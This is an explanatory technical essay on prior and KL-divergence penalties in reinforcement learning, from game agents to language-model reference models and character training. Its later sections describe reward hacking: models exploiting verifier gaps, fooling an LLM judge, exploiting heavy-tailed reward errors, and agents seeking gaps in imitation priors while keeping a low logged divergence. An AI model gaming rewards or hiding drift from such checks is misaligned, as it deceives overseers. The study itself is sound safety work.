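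| Customer | Portfolio, trained agent (million kroner) | Portfolio, fixed mixture | Satisfaction index, trained agent | Satisfaction index, fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.9 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 22.0 | 21.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| C | 22.7 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| D | 23.8 | 22.6 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

The trained agent never did worse than the fixed mixture, and it did clearly better for customer D. But the satisfaction index used to compare them was also the agent's training reward. The index weights each asset by how much a person with the customer's profile should like it, and no customer took part in the evaluation. The fixed mixture is the prior, so the table shows how much the reward adds to it. Measuring the prior's own contribution would require a comparison with an agent trained on the satisfaction index without a penalty.

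### Bribes with a risk of arrest

Vishwanath and Omlin's 2024 experiment with *Papers, Please* was the first to apply the method to a moral dilemma. The officer could earn money from bribes but risked arrest. According to Ghasemi and Crowley's summary, the penalty moved behaviour towards the prior at every arrest probability tested. The frequency of the virtuous action rose with λ and approached the prior's value when λ was large.

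The formula for the squared-error penalty predicts this pattern only when bribery is profitable. For example, the simplified officer could have a prior of 0.1 for accepting, with a reward of 1 for a bribe and −4 for an arrest.

| Chance of arrest | Average gain from accepting | Probability of accepting, λ = 1 | Probability of accepting, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
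| 40% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the last row, a heavier regularisation penalty makes the officer less honest. The risk of arrest alone would stop it from taking any bribes, but the penalty pulls it back towards a prior under which it takes one in ten. A designer who expects strict enforcement should therefore use a prior with a bribe rate closer to zero.

Ghasemi and Crowley object that the setting is highly simplified, with a single agent and externally fixed arrest probabilities. For instance, the officer's conduct doesn't affect how closely anyone watches it. Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that the game had only one dilemma and few actions.

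In their next experiment, the prior varied with the state. An agent delivering pizza on a grid modelled on Manhattan learned different preferences for different regions of the map. *Localized Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable State-Specific Decision-Making*, listed on the University of Bergen's *Ajay Vishwanath* page, is apparently the paper on this experiment. *Fog of Love* uses the same form of penalty in a much larger game.

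### The set-up of *Fog of Love*

Two agents play 100 scenes together. In each scene, they choose simultaneously from the same three options. Each agent observes 44 numbers, including its own goals, both agents' current scores and the contents of the options, but not its partner's goals. Choosing the same option usually raises the agents' satisfaction with the relationship, and choosing different ones lowers it.

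Vishwanath and Omlin use three main measures. The success rate is the share of goals that the agents reach, counting both trait goals and the goal of 30 points for satisfaction. The goal error is the total amount by which the agents fall short on the goals they miss. The test score is the average reward over 200 further games. The baseline agents use the same learning algorithm with no penalty.

| Prior | Success rate | Favoured goal reached | Goal error | Test score |
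|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.39 | – | 77.73 | 29.69 |
| Uniform | 0.57 | – | 26.38 | 34.79 |
| Players favour different option numbers (6 pairings) | 0.36–0.49 | – | 34.16–48.84 | 38.1–44.8 |
| Players favour the same option number (3 pairings) | 0.52–0.69 | – | 15.67–25.48 | 15.1–31.7 |
| Each player favours one trait (4 pairings) | 0.58–0.63 | 0.98–0.99 | 30.47–60.23 | 31.45–35.37 |
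| Both players favour satisfaction | 0.65 | 0.95 | 13.13 | −8.02 |

The trait priors in the fifth row come from the rule described earlier, with λ = 5.

### A weak baseline

The uniform prior favours no trait and no option, yet it raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.57 and cut the goal error by two thirds. It also raised the average reward, although a penalty normally lowers it. This suggests that the baseline agents had not learned the game well and that almost any pressure to vary their choices would have helped. Vishwanath and Omlin liken the effect to ordinary regularisation in machine learning, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

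The baseline's results on single traits support the same conclusion. It reached its goal for each trait between 51% and 53% of the time, even though the goals are not demanding. Those in the paper's examples are between 2 and 7 points. Even if only one option in ten raised a given trait, about 27% of scenes would contain such an option, so an agent that always took it and avoided options that lower the trait would gain about 27 points in 100 scenes.

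A fairer test is therefore to compare the trait priors with the uniform prior. Their success rates are only 0.01 to 0.06 higher, their goal errors are larger in all four pairings, and their test scores are about the same. They do raise success on the favoured trait to 98–99%, a gain too large to be chance. The penalty can thus direct an agent's attention to one of several goals, though here the reward already favours that goal.

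### How much of the difference is chance

Vishwanath and Omlin averaged the baseline over 24 simulations and the trait agents over 5 or 10 trials, and reported no margins of error. The game's design partly makes up for this, because several of their experiments are equivalent. Since the options are random, a pair that favours options 2 and 1 faces the same task as one that favours options 3 and 1. The six pairings of this kind should differ only by chance, and their success rates range from 0.36 to 0.49.

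The baseline's success rate of 0.39 lies inside that range. The pair at 0.36 did worse than the baseline and two others scored only 0.40, although the paper states that agents with fixed preferences have a consistently higher success rate. The goal errors and test scores of these agents are consistently better than the baseline's. The three pairings in which both players favour the same option had success rates of 0.52, 0.68 and 0.69. They did well mainly because matching choices raise satisfaction.

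The traits are also interchangeable, and nothing in the rules explains why two players who both favour discipline had a goal error of 60.23, about twice the 30.47 of two players who both favour gentleness.

Some agents had priors for several traits at once, and their results were averaged over seven trials. When the second player favoured all six traits and the first favoured none, the success rate on favoured traits dropped to 86%. Vishwanath and Omlin attribute the drop to conflicts between traits, since the same option can help one trait and hurt another. But when the players swapped roles, the conflicts were the same and the rate was 98%, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

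In another pairing, the agents reached 99% of their favoured trait goals, 71% of the other trait goals, and 63% of all goals. The overall figure is lower than both because it also counts the satisfaction goal, which these agents must have missed more often than their trait goals.

### Cooperation at a weight of 1000

To make agents cooperate, Vishwanath and Omlin used satisfaction as the favoured goal and raised λ from 5 to 1000. The agents then reached satisfaction 95% of the time, compared with 8% for the baseline. Their success on trait goals rose only from 0.52 to 0.53, so nearly all the improvement in overall success came from satisfaction. The average reward fell from 29.69 to −8.02.

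With a weight (λ) of 1000, the reward has almost no influence on choices that the rule covers. If one of three options has a value one point above the other two, its probability rises by 0.2 when λ is 5 and by 0.001 when λ is 1000. In these scenes the cooperative agents practically copied their prior, and the paper doesn't report how well an agent would play by following the prior alone.

The rule's bias towards the first suitable option probably helped the players. Both see the options in the same order, so both priors favour the same choice and the players tend to match, which raises satisfaction further.

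Vishwanath and Omlin interpret the heavy weight as a sign that agents are less inclined to cooperate and need more incentive. Their own worked example suggests a simpler explanation. In it, two players pick different options, each suited to that player's own trait goal. Both earn a reward of 1, although they lose 3 points of satisfaction for the mismatch. If the program calculates rewards this way, the baseline had no direct incentive to match its partner. In that case, its 8% success on satisfaction is weak evidence of what ordinary reinforcement learning can do.

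The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison with an agent whose reward includes the points gained or lost by matching or, for the trait experiments, an agent that earns a bonus for choosing the option the rule favours. Its results therefore can't support the claim that the penalty makes careful reward design unnecessary. They show that adding information about a goal through the penalty works better than leaving it out.

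### What happens as the weight rises

Vishwanath and Omlin varied λ for the cooperative agents from 0.001 to 100,000. The results depend heavily on the measure.

- Success on satisfaction rises towards 100%.
- Success on the trait goals tends to fall, with a peak at about λ = 100.
- Overall success has two peaks, at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1000.
- The goal error and the average reward both fall steadily.

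They attribute the peak at 0.1, where the penalty is still too weak to make the agents cooperate, to the general benefit that the uniform prior also gave. The fall in goal error mostly reflects the size of the goals, so it doesn't show improvement on every goal. An agent that misses satisfaction by 26 points adds 26 to the error, while missing a trait goal usually adds far less. This measure therefore favours giving up several traits to secure satisfaction. A designer who valued each goal equally would use the success rate, and one who trusted the reward would choose a small λ.

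The penalty for fixed preferences, as printed, could not have produced any of these effects, because it averages the differences between the policy and the prior without squaring them. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the differences always add up to zero. For example, they are 0.12, −0.55 and 0.43 for a policy of (0.32, 0.05, 0.63) and a prior of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Training with the printed formula is therefore the same as training the baseline. The state-dependent version in the same paper squares the differences, as do the group's earlier papers, so this is presumably a misprint.

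The test games use new scenes from the same random generator as training, and the agent plays with the partner it trained alongside. The new scenes rule out simple memorisation, which the investment experiments don't, but the incentives and the partner are the same as in training.

### Whether the penalty can harm learning

Several of the group's papers claim that policy regularisation never harms convergence, and Maree goes further, saying that the method is guaranteed to have no adverse effects. The investment papers support this by citing an analysis of KL regularisation, but the group's own penalty is a squared error.

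Maree and Omlin's experiments don't support a guarantee. The extraversion investor, whose prior agreed with the reward, matched its prior within 5 training steps. The other investors needed 100 to 200 steps, and one run stalled before recovering. Maree and Omlin suggest that the penalty made training more stable than usual for their algorithm, but they show no run without it for comparison.

The agents that combined the five investors are a clearer counterexample. With networks that did not account for the order of a customer's spending over time, results varied between training runs and were often worse than the fixed mixture, despite the penalty. Maree and Omlin solved the problem by changing the type of network.

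The experiments described earlier, which used increasingly narrow priors, refute the claim as a general rule for KL penalties. The *Fog of Love* results do support the weaker claim that a mild penalty can improve an agent that was learning badly without one.

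## Using a reference model as the prior in language-model training

A language model also has a policy. Its state is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, its action is the next token, and the network gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. There are too many states for anyone to write a prior by hand, so developers copy the model just before reinforcement learning starts, freeze the copy, and use its probabilities as π0. This frozen copy is the *reference model*.

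In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin used the prior to specify a preference their agents lacked, and the penalty trained the agents to adopt it. In language-model training, by contrast, the prior is a frozen copy of the initial policy, so the penalty starts at zero and can only resist later changes. If the copy takes bribes, the penalty makes it harder to train the policy to refuse them. A developer who wants an honest model therefore has to make the copy honest first, by some other means.

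The reward can still make behaviour that is rare in the reference model more common, but the reference model limits how much. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, rewrites the officer's formula in terms of pass rates. If a share q of the reference model's outputs is acceptable, the share after training is e^c·q / (1 − q + e^c·q), where c is the extra reward for an acceptable output divided by β. If the reference model refuses 2% of bribes and refusing earns 1 more unit of reward than accepting, training with β = 1 raises the refusal rate to about 5%.

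### Building a reference that has the character

*Character training* is the usual name for giving a language model a lasting persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open implementation. They applied it to three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 11 personas, from "loving" to "sarcastic" and "misaligned". It has three stages:

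1. Write a *constitution*, which here is a list of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. Show the constitution to a larger model and have it answer many prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes the in-character answers more likely and the others less likely.
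3. Have the resulting model write about itself (10,000 texts) and converse with itself (2,000 conversations), then train it on all 12,000 texts.

The third stage makes the model keep its persona more consistently. In one test, the original model answered a prompt in its usual assistant's voice, and the trained model then continued when the user asked for more. A classifier was used to identify the intended persona from the continuation. Its score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 after the second stage and 0.86 to 0.95 after the third.

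Regularising towards a reference model preserves its faults as well as its character. Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned persona notably reduced general ability, but in their results one model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the "flourishing" persona and to 47.4 with the "loving" one. A penalty for diverging from either of these versions would help to preserve the lower score too. Maiya and colleagues did not use their models as references in later reinforcement learning.

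*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) suggests that a constitution should describe who the model is ("I am risk-averse") rather than list what to do in each situation. One of the paper's models needed more than about two million tokens of character training before it improved, so a developer who stops early may freeze a reference model that has hardly any of the character.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model first on documents about its constitution, then on answers that followed the constitution, and finally by reinforcement learning with another model as judge. Lying on a test of factual questions fell after the first two stages and returned almost to its original rate after the third. Scores for science knowledge and instruction-following dropped after the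 first stage and recovered by the end. An earlier checkpoint was therefore more honest than the final one. The starting model's character is also not enough protection by itself, since later training that rewarded breaking the rules still taught the model to break them.

### From an answer to a penalty

With the reference frozen, each round of training goes as follows.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, and record the probability of every token it chose.
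2. Run the reference over the same answers and record the probability it gives to each of those tokens. The reference writes no text of its own.
3. Subtract the logarithms to get each token's log ratio, ln π − ln π0.
4. Score the answers with the task reward.
5. Weight the log ratios by β, include them in the reward or the loss, and update the policy.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole answer. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers is the policy's KL divergence from the reference. There are too many possible answers to calculate this average exactly, so developers estimate it from samples.

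Suppose the officer is a language model that can only reply "accept" or "refuse", with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Once the policy accepts with probability 0.232, each "accept" has a log ratio of 0.841. Each "refuse" has a log ratio of −0.159, which is negative because the policy is less likely than the reference to refuse. The average is 0.232 × 0.841 − 0.768 × 0.159, or 0.073 nats, the same divergence as before. With β = 1, subtracting the log ratios from the rewards gives both replies the same score, 0.159, so training stops here.

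The log ratios add up across tokens, so long answers can incur a large penalty. An average log ratio of 0.001 over 7,000 tokens of reasoning sums to 7 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7, which is most of the reward if a correct answer earns 1.

### Why the placement changes the gradient

The table of estimators in the previous section showed that the simplest one, K1, has no effect in the loss but works in the reward. The explanation is that an update to the policy changes the average penalty in two ways. It changes how likely each answer is, and it changes the penalty attached to each answer, because the log ratio itself contains π. For any estimator k,

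∇E[k] = E[ k · ∇ln π ] + E[ ∇k ]

Putting the penalty in the reward gives only the first term, because the training program treats rewards as fixed numbers. If the penalty is in the loss instead, automatic differentiation gives only the second term, because it does not pass through the random choice of tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out how this affects the K1 and K3 estimators.

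For K1, ∇k is ∇ln π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The first term is therefore the whole gradient, so K1 gives the correct gradient when used in the reward. It is useless in the loss because its gradient there averages to zero.

K3 must be in both the loss and the reward to give the gradient of KL(π‖π0). In the loss alone, it gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π) at each token. In the reward alone, it gives the gradient of KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π). Near the reference, the two divergences are almost equal, so the reward penalty nearly vanishes. Further away, the subtracted divergence can have the larger gradient, and the penalty then pushes the policy away from the reference. For example, if the officer already accepts more than about 73% of bribes, the penalty pushes it towards accepting all of them, even when a bribe is worth nothing.

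The table compares the officer's result (for a bribe of 1 and β = 1) with what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

| Estimator and placement | Officer accepts | Training of the language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.232 | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the reward | 1 | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
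| K3 in the loss | 0.316 | Stable, lower scores |

K1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that in the other runs it added noise that averages to zero but still disturbs training. Of the two versions that work, K1 in the reward scored higher at β = 0.05. Its advantage was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other.

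However, accuracy is a poor guide to how well a penalty preserves a model's character. Both working versions scored higher with a weaker penalty, so a good score may partly reflect the model's freedom to diverge from the reference model.

The difference is also smaller when the policy stays close to the reference. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this range and found that it reached similar rewards at the same distance from the reference whichever divergence the penalty was based on. But with the faulty version, which applies no real penalty, the model drifted further for the same reward. According to *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), Tang and Munos found this mistake in many open-source programs.

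Putting the penalty in the reward rather than the loss also makes training account for the later penalties that an early token leads to. Suppose a friendly opening sentence often leads a model to give in later. A penalty in the reward makes that opening less common, while a penalty in the loss corrects each token given the text before it and doesn't discourage the opening for what follows.

Another error arises when the training data is slightly out of date. Developers often make several updates from one batch of answers for efficiency, so the policy has changed since it generated them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, corrects K3 for this by multiplying it by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled.

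The correction has a large effect on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. As *iGRPO* (2026) shows, uncorrected K3 in the loss multiplies the update for a token by π0/π − 1. If the reference refuses with probability 0.9 and the policy now refuses with probability 0.001, the multiplier is 899, and one sampled refusal can dominate the update. If the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the answer, DeepSeek's correction changes the multiplier to the size of the log ratio, which is 6.8 in this case. The corrected gradient is also that of KL(π‖π0), the intended divergence.

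Another way to reduce noise is to calculate the divergence over the entire vocabulary at each position of a sampled answer, instead of using only the token the model chose (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*). The only remaining noise comes from which answers are sampled, and the gradient is still correct on average.

A developer can easily check an implementation of the penalty by setting the task reward to zero and starting the policy some distance from the reference. If the penalty works, training will bring the policy back to the reference.

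### What the Bayesian reading implies for variety

Without a penalty, training pushes a language model, like the unregularised officer, to put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Models trained this way to translate, summarise or hold conversations have become repetitive and less fluent.

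With the penalty, the reward only updates the reference model, and β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update, whereas training with a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

The formula for π* shows what becomes of the variety in the reference's answers. For any two answers a and b,

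π*(a) / π*(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose the reference model refuses bribes politely 60% of the time, curtly 20% and jokingly 10%. If the reward treats all refusals alike, the trained model keeps them in the ratio 6:2:1, however often it accepts a bribe. The penalty therefore preserves the variety already in the reference model without adding to it.

How much of the reference model's diversity survives training depends on the penalty weight, β. If the reward model scores polite refusals 0.1 higher than curt ones, the odds of polite over curt rise by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1. At β = 0.02 they rise by a factor of 148, and curt refusals nearly disappear. Korbak and colleagues say their account explains how penalised training maintains the reference's fluency and diversity. For diversity, that holds only if β is large compared with the differences in reward between good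 answers.

They also separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For an absolute rule, such as never cursing, the target can be the reference with every answer that breaks the rule removed and the other probabilities scaled up. (The paper's formula, evidently by mistake, keeps the answers that contain curses and removes the rest.) A developer can approximate a target by reinforcement learning or by sampling from the unchanged reference and discarding bad answers.

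A related method samples N answers and keeps the best. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* gives an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on its divergence from the reference. For the best of 16, the bound is 1.8 nats, which gives a sense of how much a model can change within a nat or two of the reference.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't yet explain why reward has been observed to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. The formula partly explains this pattern. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy at each β has an average reward exactly σ·√(2·KL) higher than the reference model's. This doesn't explain why a policy halfway through training should already be close to one of these best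 policies.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Many developers no longer use a reference model when they train for reasoning. *BFS-PO* (2026) reports that DAPO, an influential variant of GRPO, removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams have also dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

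One reason to omit the penalty is that the model can then move further from the starting model. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on school mathematics with rule-checked answers, a model with half a billion parameters scored 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a model three times the size, the penalty made almost no difference (72.9% without, 72.4% with). But the penalty helped when another language model judged the answers. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and finished with 1.9% of its answers correct, compared with 55.5% with the penalty.

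Other reasons are practical, because a reference model takes up memory and computing time. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, says that the policy and the reference together did not fit on the project's two graphics processors. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) disables the penalty in both methods it compares, so that neither has to run a reference. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero and loads no reference.

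Developers who keep the penalty mostly want stable training. Ackermann and colleagues say this is why the developers of Kimi, another family of large models, keep it. Shah and colleagues found that training on answers from a policy several updates old became unstable without a penalty, and that using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

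Including a penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't guarantee that training preserves any of that model's traits. The penalty weights (β) in *Where RL Breaks* (2026) are 0.001 and 0.0001. At β = 0.001, if one answer earns just 0.01 more reward than another, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing it over the other by about 22,000. That policy would therefore give up almost any trait that lowers reward. A weight this small may still slow the drift from the reference model, and it may preserve variety among answers with exactly equal rewards.

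The anchor may also be a more recent policy than the starting model. In experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) that trained models from scratch, the penalty measured the distance from the policy that had written the latest batch of answers. Removing this penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were rare. Like Zhang and Ba's running average, this anchor moves with the policy, so it can't preserve a character over a whole run.

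None of these reports drops the penalty for reasons to do with character. But if a developer trains a model with a carefully built character on mathematics without the penalty, nothing in the objective protects that character, so it survives only where the reward doesn't work against it. DeepSeek-V3.2 trains reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage. With such a mixture, a developer could vary the penalty by subject, using a heavy one on conversations, where character shows most, and a light one on mathematics.

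### Resetting the reference during training

A *reference reset* replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy partway through training. The penalty drops to zero, then grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proposed resets in 2025 to stop the penalty from dominating the reward.

In theory, resetting the reference only lowers the effective penalty weight. If each stage reaches its best policy, that policy is the previous reference multiplied by exp(r/β). After k stages, the policy is the original reference multiplied by exp(k·r/β), which is also the best policy for a single run at weight β/k. For the officer, with a bribe of 1 and β = 1, the probability of accepting rises just as it did when the prior followed the policy. The table adds the equivalent weights and the distances from each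 reference.

| Stages completed | Equivalent weight in a single run | Probability of accepting | KL from the stage's own reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.115 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.691 | 0.117 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.858 | 0.076 | 1.584 |

A training program would normally log the fourth column. It never exceeds 0.12 nats, even as the officer goes from refusing most bribes to taking most of them. Anyone who uses resets should therefore keep the original reference and also measure the distance from it.

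Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets are equivalent to a lighter penalty. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, then used a separate, larger reward model to compare their summaries with reference summaries. The larger model stood in for the true reward, so no people judged the summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
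|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better in three of the four cases. For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also tried a range of fixed weights, and none matched the resets. The theoretical equivalence therefore doesn't describe the results of training in practice.

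They explain this by the path that training takes. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles where small changes to its network hardly affect the reward. The learned reward model was more accurate in these flat regions, whereas sharp peaks in the reward are often errors in the model. The next stage therefore starts where the reward is more trustworthy, although reaching that region takes many more training steps.

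The advantage was less consistent on a second task, which was to follow general instructions. Resets beat a fixed reference at one of three model sizes, and only by 17.4% to 16.9%. At the largest size they lost by 49.2% to 52.8%. Replacing the KL penalty with a direct penalty on large gradients worked better, winning at all three sizes.

In both tasks the reward was at least meant to measure what the researchers wanted, so moving away from the starting model could be an improvement. When the reward works against a disposition, some of that disposition is lost with each reset, as with the officer's honesty.

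A developer who wants both could use two penalties, one towards a reference that is reset and one towards the original character-trained model, which stays fixed. With a weight of 1 on each, the officer would accept bribes with probability 0.155 after the first stage, then 0.190, 0.210 and 0.221 after the next three. The probability never passes 0.232, the value for the fixed penalty alone, however many resets follow. These figures are calculated only for the ideal policy, and the summarisation results show that real training can depart from it.

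## How the penalty fails during training, and the signs of it

A developer can code the penalty correctly, choose a sensible weight and still get an agent that has lost its disposition. The agent may also have learned reward hacking, scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. In several of these failures, the logged divergence stays low throughout training.

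### A small divergence can hide a large change

Suppose the officer is a language model whose reference version asks a traveller for a bribe in 1 conversation out of 1,000. A policy that asks every time has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. Over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.007 nats per token, which looks negligible in a training log.

Asking less often costs much less. If the policy changes nothing except the probability of the act, from q to p, the divergence of the whole conversation is

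KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The table gives the highest probability that a policy can reach within a given total.

| Probability under the prior | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 13% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

A divergence of half a nat from the prior lets the policy raise the act's probability from 0.1% to about 13%. If the act were a thousand times rarer under the prior, the same divergence would still let it reach 5%. Whether training raises the act's probability this much depends on the reward, but the penalty doesn't prevent it.

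*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that learn from a *verifier*, a program that checks answers automatically. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the divergence K can't exceed the share of answers that the verifier initially rejects, divided by β. The probability of a hack can then differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2).

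At half a nat, this bound allows a change of 50 percentage points. It is loose for rare hacks, for which the exact limit in the table is 13%. Both limits restrict how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty therefore guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence is small. If the reference hacks 30% of the time, staying close to it preserves the hacking.

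Their experiment with a language model of half a billion parameters shows how badly training can go from such a start. The model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

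The verifier gives the same reward for both kinds of accepted answer, so the reward did not favour the hacks. Under the formula for π*, which describes only the best policy, the probability of both kinds would grow by the same factor, and hacks would remain half of the accepted answers. During training, however, the network may learn to copy the hint faster than it learns to apply the rules, since copying is presumably easier to learn, and each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely.

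Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to push the policy away from hacks, without slowing the rise in acceptance. On the test set, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

### Rewards with rare but enormous errors

How well a KL penalty limits the harm from a faulty reward also depends on how large the reward's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward used in training as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

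One can prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any divergence ε > 0, some policy earns more than M on average and stays within ε of the reference. The policy in the proof copies the reference, except that it makes answers with rewards above some threshold t more likely.

Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. The next table shows three ways to raise the average reward by about 15.

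| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The more extreme the rewards the policy targets, the less often it needs to obtain one, and the divergence falls towards zero. If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 112.5 nats under the square-root rule from the previous section.

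If the true value V is light-tailed, the extreme rewards must come from errors. As the divergence shrinks, the average true value of the policy's answers approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's, even while the reward climbs. But the paper also proves that if V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

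The first theorem proves that bad policies exist close to the reference, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They are more worried about programs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally that a policy trained this way can gain reward without extra divergence by making its rare hacks more extreme, and that the quality of its ordinary answers will fall before the hacks disappear.

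They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one outlier left the larger model's result on random tokens ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain from this exploit, though a stronger search might find a better one.

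Light tails alone don't make a reward safe, because the second theorem also assumes that the errors are independent of the true value. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why other researchers have seen quality fall when training optimises a learned reward too much.

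The obvious remedy is to cap the reward. If the officer's reward for any bribe is capped at 1, the officer is as likely to accept a bribe of 10 as a bribe of 1, with probability 0.232 when β = 1. A cap is harmful where extreme outcomes matter, since a trading agent whose losses are capped has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a loss at the cap. The sign of the problem in the logs is an average reward that rises while the median stays flat, because a few episodes account for most of the gain.

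### A prior that only imitates the people one trusts

When a prior is learned from records of human conduct, the penalty measures the agent's distance from a model of the people, not from the people the designer trusts. The model can differ from them most in the cases that matter most. Suppose honest officers would never take a bribe in cryptocurrency, but their records contain hardly any such offers, so the cloned prior accepts 5% of them. An agent that copies this prior has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the officers.

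*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent will seek out these gaps. A careful imitator can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to acts that the humans it imitates would never commit. An agent pursuing reward can then make those acts more likely. Simple behaviours are especially open to this because a good imitator tends not to rule them out, and "do whatever earns the most reward" is a fairly simple rule.

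The proof uses an idealised imitator that combines every computable account of how people behave, halving an account's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Every account has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event E and then maximise reward. Until E first happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them. If the variant takes 10 more bits to write, it keeps at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. An agent that switches to the variant after E therefore adds at most about 6.9 nats to its total penalty, however long it goes on maximising reward.

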